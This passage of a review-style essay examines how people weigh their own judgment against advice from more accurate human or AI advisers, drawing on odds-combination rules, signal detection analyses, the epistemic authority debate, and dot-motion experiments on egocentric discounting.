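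Timmermann (2006), in *Forecast Combinations*, reports that simple combinations that ignore correlations often do better than attempts to estimate the best weights. This is a good reason not to fine-tune a weight, but it gives little reason to average one's own opinion with that of a much better adviser. In the example, averaging does worse than copying the adviser even when their errors are unrelated.

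Correlation also affects which people are worth keeping in a decision. *The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (2012) draws on Hogarth (1978) to explain that a panel of less expert but independent judges can outperform a more expert panel whose members make the same mistakes. The same is true of one person and one AI. Someone with a typical error of 10 who shares no errors with the AI can reduce the AI's error from 5 to 4.5. A more accurate person, with a typical error of 7 but errors that have a correlation of 0.6 with the AI's, can reduce it only to 4.95.

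In some real data, people and AI tend to make errors on the same cases. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, analysed more than 41,000 human decisions from 10 datasets, including skin cancer diagnosis and the detection of fake videos. The AI was right 77% of the time. In 21% of all cases the AI was right and the person's own answer was wrong, and in 13% the person was right and the AI was wrong. So people's own answers were right on about 73% of the cases that the AI got right, but on only about 57% of those it got wrong. If the errors were unrelated, the two figures would be the same. The correlation these averages imply is modest, about 0.15, but it means that people were less accurate on the cases where the AI's answer needed correcting.

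### Yes-or-no decisions

A person cannot settle halfway between "operate" and "don't operate", but if they and the adviser are both calibrated, they can combine the two opinions using how confident each of them is. The method uses odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false.

Suppose a patient has either condition A or condition B, and the two were equally likely before anyone examined the patient. The doctor is 60% confident in A, which makes the odds 1.5 to 1 for A. An AI that used different evidence is 80% confident in B, which makes the odds 4 to 1 for B. Dividing 4 by 1.5 gives combined odds of about 2.7 to 1 for B, or 73%. The doctor should switch to B but be less sure of it than the AI is. If the doctor had also favoured B at 60%, the odds would multiply to 6 to 1, or 86%, which is higher than either the doctor's or the AI's confidence.

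When the two possibilities were not equally likely to begin with, both opinions already include the starting odds, so multiplying them counts the starting odds twice. The correct rule divides by them once:

combined odds = person's odds × adviser's odds / starting odds

Two independent opinions can justify much more confidence together than either does alone. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects 0.1% of people. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. One flag raises the probability of disease to only 6.5%, but two independent flags raise it to 83.1%. Averaging the two opinions would leave it at 6.5%, which would be right if the AI had merely repeated what it read in the doctor's notes.

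When the options are equally likely at the outset and the evidence is independent, the rule is to go with whoever is more confident. This works only if stated confidence matches how often each party is right. Suppose the doctor favors A and claims 85% confidence but is right only 60% of the time, while the AI favors B and is right 80% of the time. The odds rule then gives 59% for A, so the doctor keeps A, although the true probability of B is 73%. Overconfidence in the AI can also lead to the wrong choice. If the AI is right 80% of the time but claims 98%, it will overrule a doctor who is justifiably 90% confident, although the doctor's answer is more likely to be right.

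For this rule to work, each stated figure has to be about right. Being calibrated on average, as Ben was in the earlier example, is not enough. In practice, the adviser needs sensitivity as well as calibration.

Sensitivity can still add less than expected. Suppose a person answers 60 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and an AI answers 80 correctly, with unrelated errors. If both always state the same confidence, the person should follow the AI every time and will score 80. If the AI is instead 95% confident on 60 questions, of which it gets 57 right, and 57.5% confident on the other 40, of which it gets 23 right, the person should follow it on the first group and trust themselves on the second, and will score 81. If the person is also 90% confident on 20 questions, of which they get 18 right, and close to guessing on the rest, the best score rises to about 83. The gains are smaller than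 for questions with many possible answers because an AI's least confident answer to a yes-or-no question is still right about half the time.

### When it pays to reject advice

Many people don't combine odds. They form an opinion, see that the AI disagrees, and either switch or stay. Berger and colleagues describe this with signal detection theory, a method from psychology that separates how well someone distinguishes two kinds of event from how readily they respond. (They use it to compare ordinary AI advice with the hybrid confirmation tree, in which a second person settles disagreements.) The two kinds of event here are correct and incorrect advice. The hit rate, HR, is the share of correct advice that people accept when they had disagreed with it. The false alarm rate, FAR, is the same share for incorrect advice. With p_H for the person's accuracy alone and p_AI for the AI's, and assuming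 independent errors, the accuracy of the advised person is

p_H·p_AI + p_H·(1 − p_AI)·(1 − FAR) + (1 − p_H)·p_AI·HR

The first term covers the cases that both the person and the AI get right. The second covers cases where the person is right and rejects the AI's mistake. The third covers cases where the person is wrong and accepts the AI's correction. The model assumes that nobody changes their mind when the AI agrees with them.

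To find out when the advised person beats the AI, subtract p_AI. What remains is a comparison of two kinds of rejection. The person gains p_H·(1 − p_AI)·(1 − FAR) by rejecting wrong advice and loses (1 − p_H)·p_AI·(1 − HR) by rejecting correct advice. The gain is larger only if

(1 − FAR) / (1 − HR) > [(1 − p_H) / p_H] · [p_AI / (1 − p_AI)]

The left side is how many times more often the person rejects wrong advice than correct advice. In the earlier example, where the person is right 60% of the time and the AI 80%, only the AI is right in 32 cases and only the person is right in 12, so the left side has to be above 32/12, or about 2.7. If the AI is right 95% of the time, those counts become 38 and 3, and the threshold rises to 12.7. At 99%, the threshold is 66.

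These factors are hard to reach. In the pooled data of Berger and colleagues, people who disagreed with the AI accepted its advice in 34% of the cases where it was correct and rejected it in 80% of the cases where it was wrong. They rejected wrong advice only about 1.2 times as often as correct advice (80% against 66%). To match the AI's accuracy, they needed a factor of about 1.6, because only the AI was right in 21% of cases and only the person in 13%. On these averages, the advised person would be right about 74% of the time, compared with 69% for people alone and 77% for the AI. Results varied a lot between datasets, and in one, on book reviews, people were more accurate than the AI.

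A person could miss the target because they can't tell good advice from bad or because they reject too much of both. Signal detection theory has a separate measure for each problem. Discrimination, d′, is the difference between the hit rate and the false alarm rate after each is converted to a z-score. It is 0 for someone who accepts correct and incorrect advice equally often, and 1 for someone who accepts 84% of correct advice and 50% of incorrect advice. Response bias, c, is positive for someone who tends to reject advice whatever its quality. The average rates above correspond to a d′ of about 0.4 and a c of about 0.6, which indicate poor discrimination and a clear reluctance to switch.

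The table shows the highest accuracy that a person who is right 60% of the time could reach at different levels of discrimination. It assumes they reject advice as often as is best for them.

| Discrimination (d′) | With an AI that is right 80% of the time | With an AI that is right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 80.0% | 95.0% |
| 1 | 81.6% | 95.0% |
| 2 | 86.2% | 95.7% |

If people discriminate between good and bad advice as well as they did in the pooled data, their best policy is to accept nearly all of it, and they then add nothing measurable to the AI. Even a d′ of 2 adds less than one point to the better AI's performance. Someone with such an adviser can improve a great deal by rejecting less advice. Learning to reject it more selectively adds much less.

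In one of the datasets, participants tried to spot fake hotel reviews and were right 51% of the time, while the AI was right 87% of the time. By the formula, they would have beaten the AI only if they had rejected wrong advice more than six times as often as correct advice. Berger and colleagues find that people were held back both by trouble telling correct advice from wrong advice and by relying too little on the AI. In their model, accepting more advice would have been enough for advised people to do at least as well as the hybrid confirmation tree.

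### The value of advice and the cost of misusing it

Amin and colleagues put these ideas into a general framework that splits the effect of AI advice into the value of the AI's information and a behavioural penalty for using it imperfectly. The value is how much a perfect user would improve by having the information. For squared error and some other common measures, the actual improvement is exactly the value minus the penalty.

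In the example with typical errors of 10 and 5 and no correlation, a perfect user of the AI's advice reduces the average squared error from 100 to 20, a reduction of 80. Someone who gives the AI's advice a weight of w loses 125·(w − 0.8)² of that reduction. A person who gives it a weight of 0.39 loses 21, about a quarter of the reduction, while someone who copies the AI loses only 5. If the loss exceeds the full reduction, the person would have done better without the advice.

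The value of an AI's advice depends on what it adds to the person's own knowledge, so testing the AI alone can mislead. An AI that has become better at reading X-rays may add little for an expert who already reads them well. Amin and colleagues model the person and the AI as each averaging the many small clues they have about the world. The overlap is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. They argue that overlap depends mostly on the field and stays roughly constant as AI improves, because an AI that gathers more clues from the same pool picks up new and redundant ones in a fixed proportion. A new source of data, such as an extra sensor, could change the overlap.

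They then study correlation neglect, a way of misusing advice in which a person treats the AI's opinion as independent of their own when both rest partly on the same evidence. Suppose the AI has every clue the person has and four times as many in total, an overlap of 25%. In the example, this is the case with a correlation of 0.5, where the person's opinion deserves no weight. A person who neglects the correlation will still give the advice a weight of only 0.8, which would be right for independent opinions. Their own clues then count twice, once directly and once as part of the advice. The resulting error is 5.3, compared with 5 for the AI alone.

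Four outcomes are possible, depending on the overlap and the AI's quality. Augmentation means, as usual, that advice makes the person better, and impairment means that it makes the person worse. Complementarity is the same as synergy. Automation means that the AI does best by itself. The table applies the formulas of Amin and colleagues to someone who neglects correlation and whose own information is as precise as what was common knowledge beforehand. Precision is one divided by the error variance, and an AI at 1 is as precise as the person.

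| Overlap | Person alone does best | Advised person does best | AI alone does best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | never | AI below 2.2 | AI above 2.2 |
| 60% | AI below 0.4 | AI from 0.4 to 1.2 | AI above 1.2 |
| 80% | AI below 1 | never | AI above 1 |

Advice from a weak AI can therefore harm a person who shares most of its information, even though the advice contains something new. When the AI is better than the person, the first column no longer applies, and the choice is between the advised person and the AI alone. The more information the two share, the smaller the advantage the AI needs over the person before it does better alone than the advised person does.

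Amin and colleagues call automation "ultimately unavoidable" if AI keeps improving and people do not learn to use it better. This conclusion depends entirely on people misusing the AI, since a perfect user can always give their own opinion zero weight and so never does worse than the AI alone. If people showed less correlation neglect, the AI would have to be better before it should decide by itself, which is why Amin and colleagues recommend training people and building AI systems that predict what people miss.

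The framework is theoretical, and measuring overlap in real fields is left to future work. It also covers only one bias, correlation neglect, in detail. With a better adviser, ordinary egocentric discounting probably does more harm. In the example with a correlation of 0.5, copying the adviser would give a squared error of 25. Correlation neglect adds 3 to that, while discounting the advice to an influence of 0.39 adds 28.

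### Replacing one's own reasons or weighing them

Philosophers have a related dispute about what to believe when an authority on some subject disagrees with you. An epistemic authority, in this debate, is someone in a better position than you to form true beliefs about the subject. Linda Zagzebski, in *Epistemic Authority* (2012), holds that an authority's belief gives you a reason that replaces your other reasons on the question rather than simply adding to them, which she calls preemption. It comes with content-independence, which means that if the authority had believed the opposite, you would have had the same kind of reason to believe that instead.

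Zagzebski takes the structure of this view from Joseph Raz's theory of political authority. For Raz, a legitimate authority helps people act on the reasons they already have better than they would by deciding for themselves. Zagzebski's version for belief appeals to your own careful judgment that you are more likely to form beliefs that survive reflection if you believe what the authority believes. Raz thought that people benefit from expert advice only if they let it replace their own assessment.

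There is a simple argument for deferring to a better adviser. Suppose the adviser is right 80% of the time, you are right 60% of the time, and you can't tell which disagreements you are right about. Overruling the adviser then lowers your chance of being right. On a yes-or-no question with independent errors, the adviser is right in 73% of disagreements. Your reasons may seem convincing in a particular case, but they also seemed convincing in the cases you got wrong.

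The main objection to preemption is that someone who replaces all their own reasons with an authority's advice cannot notice when the authority has gone badly wrong. If a doctor whose advice has always been sound tells you to take 4,000 pills a day, you should not take them. Defenders of preemption answer that you should then stop treating the doctor as an authority. Grundmann (2021) argues that even a layperson can do this with reasons from outside the subject, for instance that other authorities disagree or that the doctor's claims contradict each other. These checks would catch the advice about the pills, but most mistakes by a good adviser look plausible. In the 12 cases out of 100 where only the person is right, someone who replaces their own reasons will be wrong whenever the checks miss the adviser's mistake.

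The rival view is that an authority's opinion is evidence, perhaps very strong evidence, which you should weigh with everything else you know. Jennifer Lackey is a prominent defender of this view. It explains why you shouldn't take the 4,000 pills, since your evidence against taking them outweighs one doctor's word.

The main objection to weighing an authority's opinion against your own reasons is that the opinion may already take those reasons into account. A good doctor has considered the symptom that worries you, so if you set your worry against the doctor's conclusion, you count the symptom twice. Amin and colleagues call this mistake correlation neglect. A layperson is also badly placed to judge how much their own reasons are worth. Egocentric discounting suggests that many people who try to weigh an authority's opinion fairly will give it too little weight.

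Some philosophers accept part of each view. Keren argues in *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief* (2014) that Zagzebski is right about preemption but wrong to justify it by analogy with political authority, because believing someone differs in important ways from obeying them. According to *To preempt or not to preempt*, people should not adopt a general policy of either adding an authority's reasons to their own or replacing their own with them, even within a narrower class such as cases of disagreement. *Making sense of epistemic authority* (2025) asks what duties people would still have towards those who know better if they gave up preemption.

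The weighting formula helps show how much the choice between weighing and replacement matters. For estimates, the two give the same answer when r equals s_a/s_h, because the best weight on the advice is then 1. Radchenko and colleagues note that in this case the better estimate is a sufficient statistic, meaning that it contains all the information the two estimates provide about the true value. The answers are nearly the same when the adviser is far more accurate and the errors are unrelated. For example, if the person's typical error is 10 and the adviser's is 1, weighing moves the person 99% of the way to the adviser's estimate.

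For yes-or-no decisions, the two views agree even more often. The doctor who is 60% confident in A and hears an AI that is 80% confident in B should choose B on either view. The doctor's confidence in B should be 73% if the doctor weighs the two opinions, and 80% if the AI's opinion replaces the doctor's. This difference could matter if a risky treatment is worthwhile only above, say, 75% confidence. The two views lead to different choices when the person has good reason to be more confident than the adviser. A doctor who is justifiably 90% confident in A, based on independent evidence, should stay with A with 69% confidence if weighing is correct, but switch to B if replacement is correct.

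Weighing the AI's advice against one's own judgment is ideal when done perfectly, because it never reduces accuracy, but people who weigh badly can do better by copying the AI. In the first example, where the errors are unrelated, anyone who gives the AI an influence below 0.6 would be more accurate copying it. The case for copying is weakest when the person knows a specific fact that the AI lacked. If a patient mentions an allergy that is missing from the records the AI used, the doctor can take it into account without counting anything twice. If the allergy was in the records, the AI's recommendation may already reflect it, so the doctor should be slower to treat it as a reason to disagree.

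## How people use advisers that are better on one trait

People don't simply copy a better adviser, but they don't weigh its advice well either. The most detailed evidence comes from Zonca and colleagues, who varied an adviser's accuracy, confidence and sensitivity one at a time and compared each decision with what an ideal user of the same information would have done. Participants gained from almost every adviser, but the gains they missed were largest with the best ones.

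### Seven advisers

The two preregistered experiments had 89 participants, 46 in the first and 43 in the second, who volunteered through the university's mailing lists and recruitment platforms. They first did 72 trials of the dot task alone, from which the researchers recorded each person's accuracy, mean confidence and sensitivity. They then did 54 trials with each of seven advisers over two visits. The researchers told them that the advisers were artificial, behaved differently from one another and performed consistently.

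A program built each adviser from the participant's own record. On average, participants in the first experiment were right 46% of the time, were 69% confident and had a correlation of 0.23 between confidence and correctness. A participant with these averages would have met the following advisers.

| Adviser | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate | 66% | 69% | 0.23 |
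| Less accurate | 26% | 69% | 0.23 |
| More confident | 46% | 89% | 0.23 |
| Less confident | 46% | 49% | 0.23 |
| High sensitivity | 46% | 69% | 0.7 |
| No sensitivity | 46% | 69% | 0 |
| Double | 46% | 69% | 0.23 |

The program changed one number at a time, but calibration depends on both accuracy and mean confidence. The typical participant was overconfident by 23 points. The more accurate adviser was overconfident by only 3 points, so it was better than this participant on both accuracy and calibration. The less confident adviser was better only on calibration, and the high-sensitivity adviser was better only on sensitivity.

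In the first experiment, participants had to learn what each adviser was like from the feedback after every trial. In the second, they also saw a screen before each adviser that described both the participant and the adviser. The screen gave accuracy and mean confidence as percentages. For sensitivity, it showed a graph of confidence in right and wrong answers, with the average for each. The researchers explained how to read the graph but not how to use it when taking advice.

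### The Bayesian benchmark

Zonca and colleagues built a Bayesian network to find out how far participants should have moved. A Bayesian network is a model of how quantities depend on each other, and it revises their probabilities as evidence comes in. In the first experiment, it works as follows.

1. Starting point. The model treats all levels of accuracy, mean confidence and sensitivity as equally likely, for the participant and for the adviser. On every trial it also treats all directions of motion, and all three levels of difficulty, as equally likely.
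2. Evidence. It receives what the participant can see before the final decision: the two answers and the two confidence ratings.
3. Inference. It calculates how probable each direction is, given that evidence and its current estimates of both parties' traits. An answer from an accurate source counts for more, and so does high confidence from a source whose confidence has been informative.
4. Output. The centre of the resulting distribution is the optimal final decision.
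5. Learning. The model receives the true direction and revises its estimates of the traits. It starts afresh with each new adviser but keeps what it has learned about the participant.

In the second experiment, the model uses the adviser's disclosed traits from the start and does not revise them. It does not receive the participants' final decisions in either experiment. It is a standard for judging those decisions and does not describe how people reach them.

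Optimal influence is calculated with the usual formula, using the model's decision in place of the participant's. Suppose the participant first answers 40 degrees, the adviser answers 80 and the model settles on 68. Optimal influence is then 28/40, or 0.7. If the participant settles on 56 degrees, observed influence is 16/40, or 0.4. The optimality index is one minus the absolute difference between observed and optimal influence, which here is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. If the participant copied the adviser, observed influence would be 1 and the index would also be 0.7. The index therefore measures how far observed influence was from optimal, but not whether the participant gave the advice too little or too much weight.

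### Gains and missed gains

Advice raised average accuracy from 42% to 51% in the first experiment and from 43% to 53% in the second. Elsewhere, the paper gives accuracy without advice as 46% and 47%. The table shows the first experiment's results for each adviser. The influence figures are approximations based on the regression coefficients of Zonca and colleagues, and they apply to trials on which both parties are about as confident as usual. Gains are in percentage points of accuracy.

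| Adviser | Observed influence | Optimal influence | Gain | Unrealised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate | 0.43 | 0.70 | 16 | 12 |
| High sensitivity | varies with confidence | varies with confidence | 11 | 8 |
| Double | 0.37 | 0.53 | about 9 | 4 |
| Less confident | 0.31 | 0.50 | about 9 | 4 |
| More confident | 0.43 | 0.56 | about 9 | 3 |
| Less accurate | 0.31 | 0.36 | about 0 | 1 |
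| No sensitivity | varies with confidence | varies with confidence | about 9 | 0 |

(The gain of "about 9" is an average for four advisers, which follows from the overall gain. The last three unrealised gains are not statistically significant.)

The unrealised gain, which is the model's accuracy minus the participants' final accuracy, was largest with the more accurate adviser and the high-sensitivity adviser. Participants gained 16 of the 28 available points with the first and 11 of 19 with the second, slightly less than 60% in each case.

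The average of the last column is under 5 points, yet the paper states that participants left "an average of 13% (range: 2–28%)" of accuracy gains unrealised. The paper does not define these percentages, and they cannot be percentage points because the largest gap is 12. They roughly match the gaps divided by initial accuracy: 12 points is 29% of 42, one point is 2% of 42, and the average for the six advisers with a gap above zero is 13%. If the paper calculated them this way, perfect use of the advice would have added about 5 points.

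With the more accurate adviser, participants gained 16 points and finished 6 points below the adviser. Copying every answer would have gained them 22 points, and the model, which weighed the advice ideally, gained 28. Ideal weighing therefore beats copying, as Zonca and colleagues emphasise, but participants' own weighing did worse than copying. With advisers about as accurate as themselves, participants would have gained nothing by copying, but they achieved synergy, meaning that they ended up more accurate than both the adviser and themselves alone.

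The second experiment gave similar results. Participants gained 17 points with the more accurate adviser but fell 10 points short of the model. With the high-sensitivity adviser, they gained 15 and fell 6 short. They fell 4 short with their double. Their accuracy with the other four advisers was not significantly different from the model's.

### Which explanations survive

Zonca and colleagues consider five reasons people might fall short of the model. People might lack information about themselves or the adviser. They might have it but ignore some of it. They might use one fixed rule for all advisers. They might use all the information but combine it badly. Finally, a minority might do very badly while everyone else does well.

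Lack of information plausibly explains why participants in the first experiment responded weakly to differences in traits. After working with each adviser, they estimated the adviser's traits and their own. They put the more accurate adviser only 10 points above themselves, when the true difference was about 20, and the less accurate one only 6 points below. They did not reliably notice a difference between the adviser with a sensitivity of 0.7 and the one with none. People who see less than half of a difference will naturally respond to it weakly, although Zonca and colleagues call the estimates of accuracy reasonably good.

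The second experiment is the better test because participants could tell the advisers apart on every trait. Disclosing the traits hardly improved overall performance: the average optimality index was 0.01 higher than in the first experiment, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.02 to 0.05. Disclosure did reduce overconfidence, from 23 points to 16, and it brought people closer to the model in how they responded to differences in confidence. It may also have helped with the high-sensitivity adviser, where the average gain was 15 points instead of 11. That would be plausible, since people could not learn sensitivity from feedback. But different people took part in the two experiments, and this difference could be due to chance.

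The results also count against the idea that participants ignored the cues or applied one fixed rule to every adviser. They gave more weight to advisers who were more accurate or more confident on average, and to advice given with unusually high confidence. They also responded slightly more to an adviser's confidence when it was more informative than their own.

Zonca and colleagues accept the explanation that people combine cues badly, responding to the right ones by the wrong amounts. In the regression for the first experiment, an extra 20 points of accuracy raised an adviser's influence by about 0.06, when the model says it should have raised it by 0.17. An extra 20 points of mean confidence also raised it by about 0.06, compared with 0.03 in the model. An adviser could therefore gain as much influence by sounding more certain as by being right more often.

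Participants partly corrected for an adviser's habitual confidence by judging each rating against that adviser's average, but their correction was only about 40% as large as the model's. In an experiment from *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, a chapter of a doctoral thesis by Jaquiery (2021), people seem not to have made the correction at all. They got to know one adviser who used the upper part of the confidence scale and another who used the lower part, so a middling rating signalled doubt from the first and certainty from the second. In the test trials, the advice's influence depended on the rating itself and not on which adviser had given it. The experiment had only 33 participants and paid nothing for accuracy, so participants may not have bothered to learn the difference.

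### Two separate errors

Zonca and colleagues distinguish two errors people make when combining advice with their own judgment, egocentric discounting and a global-to-local deficit. Discounting lowers the weight people give to all advice, including advice from someone as accurate as they are. The deficit makes that weight change too little when the adviser is more or less accurate than they are.

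In one trial, the participant answers 40 degrees, the adviser answers 80, and both are about as confident as usual. The figures below show how the influences in the table above add up in this trial.

| Adviser | Model's final answer | Typical participant's final answer | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double | 61° | 55° | 6° |
| More accurate | 68° | 57° | 11° |
| Less accurate | 54° | 52° | 2° |

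The double is exactly as good as the participant, so the shortfall of 6 degrees with this adviser is egocentric discounting. If the adviser is more accurate, the model moves another 7 degrees towards it, from 61 to 68, but the participant moves only another 2. This 5-degree difference is the global-to-local deficit, because the participant gives the adviser's superiority some weight, but much too little.

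With the less accurate adviser, the two errors nearly cancel. The participant should trust this adviser much less than an equal but trusts it only slightly less, which gives its advice too much weight, while discounting lowers that weight. With a better adviser, both errors lead the participant to give the advice too little weight, which explains why people lose most with better advisers. It also suggests that people would make both errors with an adviser better on all three traits.

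High confidence can hide discounting in a similar way. People gave the more confident adviser more weight than they gave their double. They had no good reason to do so, but it brought them closer to the best weight. They gave the less confident adviser much less weight, although the best weight for that adviser was almost as high.

The deficit also appears in how people use an adviser's confidence. Suppose the adviser is 20 points more confident than the participant, with each one's confidence measured relative to their own average. This should raise the adviser's influence by about 0.17 if the adviser has high sensitivity. It should raise it by 0.13 if the adviser's confidence contains no information, because the participant's relative doubt is still a reason to move toward the advice. The actual increases were 0.11 and 0.10, so people responded to the adviser's confidence in almost the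 same way whether it was highly informative or worthless.

People were much better at using their own confidence than the adviser's. The gap between people and the model was 0.05 for their own confidence and 0.37 for the adviser's. So they discounted both the adviser's answers and the confidence that came with them.

University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* (2026), the research group's account for general readers, compares the deficit to thinking that an adviser knows more on average, "but not in this particular case". The data show that people adjust too little, but not why. People might look for reasons to make an exception each time, as the comparison suggests, or they might start from a comfortable middle weight and not move far enough from it. Zonca and colleagues relate the deficit to anchoring and to behavioural attenuation, a general tendency to respond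 too weakly to relevant information because processing it is hard.

### Differences between people

Some participants used advice far better than others. Zonca and colleagues divided all 89 into thirds by their average optimality index. The top third gained 13 points on average and improved with every adviser, even the less accurate one. The bottom third gained between 0 and 2 points with most advisers and lost 4 with the less accurate one. This comparison is partly circular, because people who decide more like the model will tend to share its accuracy, but it still shows that people can differ widely in how much they gain from the same advice.

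People whose own confidence was more informative (those with higher sensitivity) used advice better. A participant with a sensitivity of 0.3 had an optimality index about 0.07 higher than one with a sensitivity of 0.1. The relationship held after controlling for accuracy and with other measures of sensitivity. More overconfident people used advice worse, with an extra 20 points of overconfidence corresponding to an index about 0.06 lower. They also discounted advice more and responded less to the adviser's accuracy.

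Poor confidence judgments make a person's own answers less useful to combine with advice, but they do not explain these results, because the model uses the same judgments and still does better. Zonca and colleagues describe a possible "triple burden". People who are less accurate also tend to judge their own accuracy worse and use advice worse, so those who most need help benefit least from it. The evidence is only correlational. A tired or bored participant might do badly at all three, and controlling for accuracy would not fully remove this effect.

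### Discounting as a sensible habit

The experiments treat discounting advice as a mistake, and in the laboratory it is one. Jaquiery argues that it may still be a sensible habit, because advisers in ordinary life are less dependable. In his view, people come to any experiment with a hyper-prior, an expectation so general that an hour of good advice does not change it.

In the chapter *Sensitivity of advice-taking to context*, he tests whether such a habit could evolve. Each simulation has 1,000 agents who estimate a number, receive advice from one another and combine the two with a fixed weight. Those who do well over 60 decisions have more offspring, who inherit their weight with occasional small changes. When all advice is honest and as good as the agents' own estimates, the best weight on it is 0.5. Over 100 generations, the agents evolved to give advice less weight than this in three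 situations:

- Advisers occasionally gave a very misleading answer. Influence fell to the 0.2 to 0.3 often seen in experiments when this happened less than 1% of the time.
- Advice was noisier than the agents' own estimates. About 30% more noise had a similar effect.
- Advisers were honest and equally able, but some exaggerated their confidence and others did not, so agents misread each other.

The direction of these results is more convincing than their size. By the weighting formula, advice with 30% more noise than one's own estimate should still get a weight of about 0.37. Advice that is misleading 0.9% of the time, and by as much as in the simulation, should get about 0.47. The agents seem to have discounted advice more than their circumstances justified. They also could not tell when an answer was implausible, and Jaquiery accepts that people might notice advice this bad in real life.

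People are less influenced by advice when they are told the adviser might mislead them. In *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, participants estimated the dates of historical events with help from two advisers who gave equally good advice. One was labelled as always giving its best advice, and the other as sometimes misleading people. Among the 15 participants who rated at least some advice from each adviser as honest, the advice they rated honest had an influence of 0.67 when it came from the first adviser and 0.48 when it came from the second. A larger experiment with groups of advisers found a smaller difference, 0.55 against 0.44. But even the trusted adviser probably had too little influence. Its answers were off by 8 years on average, while participants' own first answers were off by 19. If those errors were unrelated, its advice should have had an influence of about 0.85.

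Zonca and colleagues reply that feedback after each trial gave participants the chance to drop any initial suspicion, and that discounting continued even when participants were told on screen that an adviser was 20 points more accurate. This shows that discounting hurt performance in their task, but not that the habit is irrational in general. If hyper-priors exist, 54 trials of feedback would probably not remove them.

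The habit would explain only part of the results, though. A general distrust of advice explains why all advisers had low influence. It might also explain some of the weak response to accuracy, if people doubted what they had seen and read about the adviser. But it doesn't explain why people would trust an adviser more for sounding confident, since confidence is easy to fake. Jaquiery admits that it also doesn't explain why people tend to give several advisers together about the same weight as one, since no sensible distrust of individual advisers would lead to that.

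### Whether the benchmark asks too much

The Bayesian model stores every trial and calculates exactly, which nobody could do in their head. The researchers also trained it on 7,680 simulated agents from the same program that produced the advisers, so it started with accurate information about how errors relate to confidence, which no participant had. Doing worse than the model therefore doesn't prove that a participant was irrational. Zonca and colleagues acknowledge that the model leaves out the effort of thinking and the limits of what people can represent. They present it as a measure of how much accuracy is achievable, and say that explaining the method people actually use will take a different model.

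Copying the more accurate adviser takes no difficult calculation, and it would have recovered 6 of the 12 missing points in the first experiment and 4 of the 10 in the second. In the second experiment, participants had seen on screen that this adviser was better, so they had all the information they needed to copy it.

*Context of advice*, Jaquiery's review of earlier work, describes studies in which people accurately combined other people's estimates and adjusted for differences in ability. This takes the same arithmetic as ordinary advice taking. In other studies, researchers secretly swapped the labels, so that participants saw their own first estimate as the advice and the advice as their own estimate. Participants favoured the number they believed was theirs. People therefore seem to discount advice because they favour whichever opinion they regard as their own, not because they find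 it difficult to combine two numbers or have better reasons for one of them.

Limited capacity better explains the global-to-local deficit, because avoiding it requires someone to keep several facts about an adviser in mind and apply them on each trial. Genç's doctoral thesis at City St George's, University of London, *Optimal versus Actual* (2026), supports this explanation with a different task. In three experiments, 632 people made investment decisions about pharmaceuticals after receiving evidence, advice or both. Genç used a Bayesian standard, as the Milan group did, and found that people changed their beliefs less than the standard required. The shortfall was larger when the information was high-quality and when people had to combine several pieces of evidence. They also gave extra weight to the information they received last. Genç attributes the pattern to limits on cognitive capacity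 rather than a basic departure from rationality.

Both projects find that people miss the most benefit when the information is best. Genç's participants under-reacted to evidence as well as advice, so a bias against other people's views cannot be the whole cause. But when they had both, they relied on the evidence and neglected the advice, and their decisions got worse. A general limit on processing information may explain why people respond too weakly to quality, and a separate preference against advice may explain why they give it too little weight to begin with. If so, making the calculation easier would help with the first problem but leave much of the second.

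## How people use an adviser that is better on every trait

People who know an adviser is better than them on every trait still move less than halfway towards its answers. Even so, they become much more accurate, and on average end up about as accurate as the adviser. These findings come from two preregistered experiments in Introzzi's thesis, which seem to be the only direct tests so far.

### The Enhanced Agent and the Alter Ego

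Participants again judged the direction of moving dots, first alone and then with advice. The first experiment had 44 participants (average age 22) and the second had 55 (average age 24). Each participant began with 90 trials alone. A program used the last 60 of these to build two advisers for that person.

| Trait | Alter Ego | Enhanced Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | same as the participant's | 20 points higher |
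| Mean confidence | same as the participant's | equal to its own accuracy |
| Correlation of confidence with correctness | same as the participant's | 0.5 |

Before each block, a screen showed participants their own accuracy, mean confidence and sensitivity next to the adviser's, so they did not have to learn from experience which adviser was better. The Enhanced Agent probably had higher sensitivity than nearly everyone. In a separate analysis of 82 participants, Introzzi found that the correlation between confidence and correctness averaged 0.24, with a maximum of 0.53.

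Each participant then did 156 trials with advice, 78 with each adviser. The main aim was to test whether money makes people use advice better, so every trial had a high or low stake. With a high stake, an accurate final answer earned €20 and an inaccurate one lost €10. With a low stake, the amounts were €1 and €0.50. In the first experiment, the stake could change from one trial to the next, and participants saw it only after giving their first answer. In the second, it stayed the same for whole blocks of trials. At the end, everyone took a reasoning test.

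### Large gains, but no lead over the adviser

The table gives the averages for each adviser. Augmentation and synergy are in percentage points.

| | Experiment 1, Alter Ego | Experiment 1, Enhanced Agent | Experiment 2, Alter Ego | Experiment 2, Enhanced Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence | 0.347 | 0.485 | 0.341 | 0.430 |
| Optimality index | 0.663 | 0.699 | 0.668 | 0.640 |
| Accuracy before advice | 38.6% | 34.0% | 44.3% | 44.5% |
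| Accuracy after advice | 44.5% | 55.4% | 50.0% | 59.3% |
| Augmentation | 6.1 | 21.5 | 5.7 | 14.8 |
| Synergy, as reported | 10.5 | 1.3 | 9.7 | 0.1 |
| Confidence after advice | 57.1% | 57.0% | 65.7% | 66.6% |

(In the discussion of the second experiment, Introzzi gives 55.4% as the final accuracy with the Enhanced Agent. The results section gives 59.3%, which fits the reported augmentation.)

The Enhanced Agent made nobody less accurate. The smallest gain by any participant was 6 points in the first experiment and zero in the second. With the Alter Ego, some people lost up to 11.5 points.

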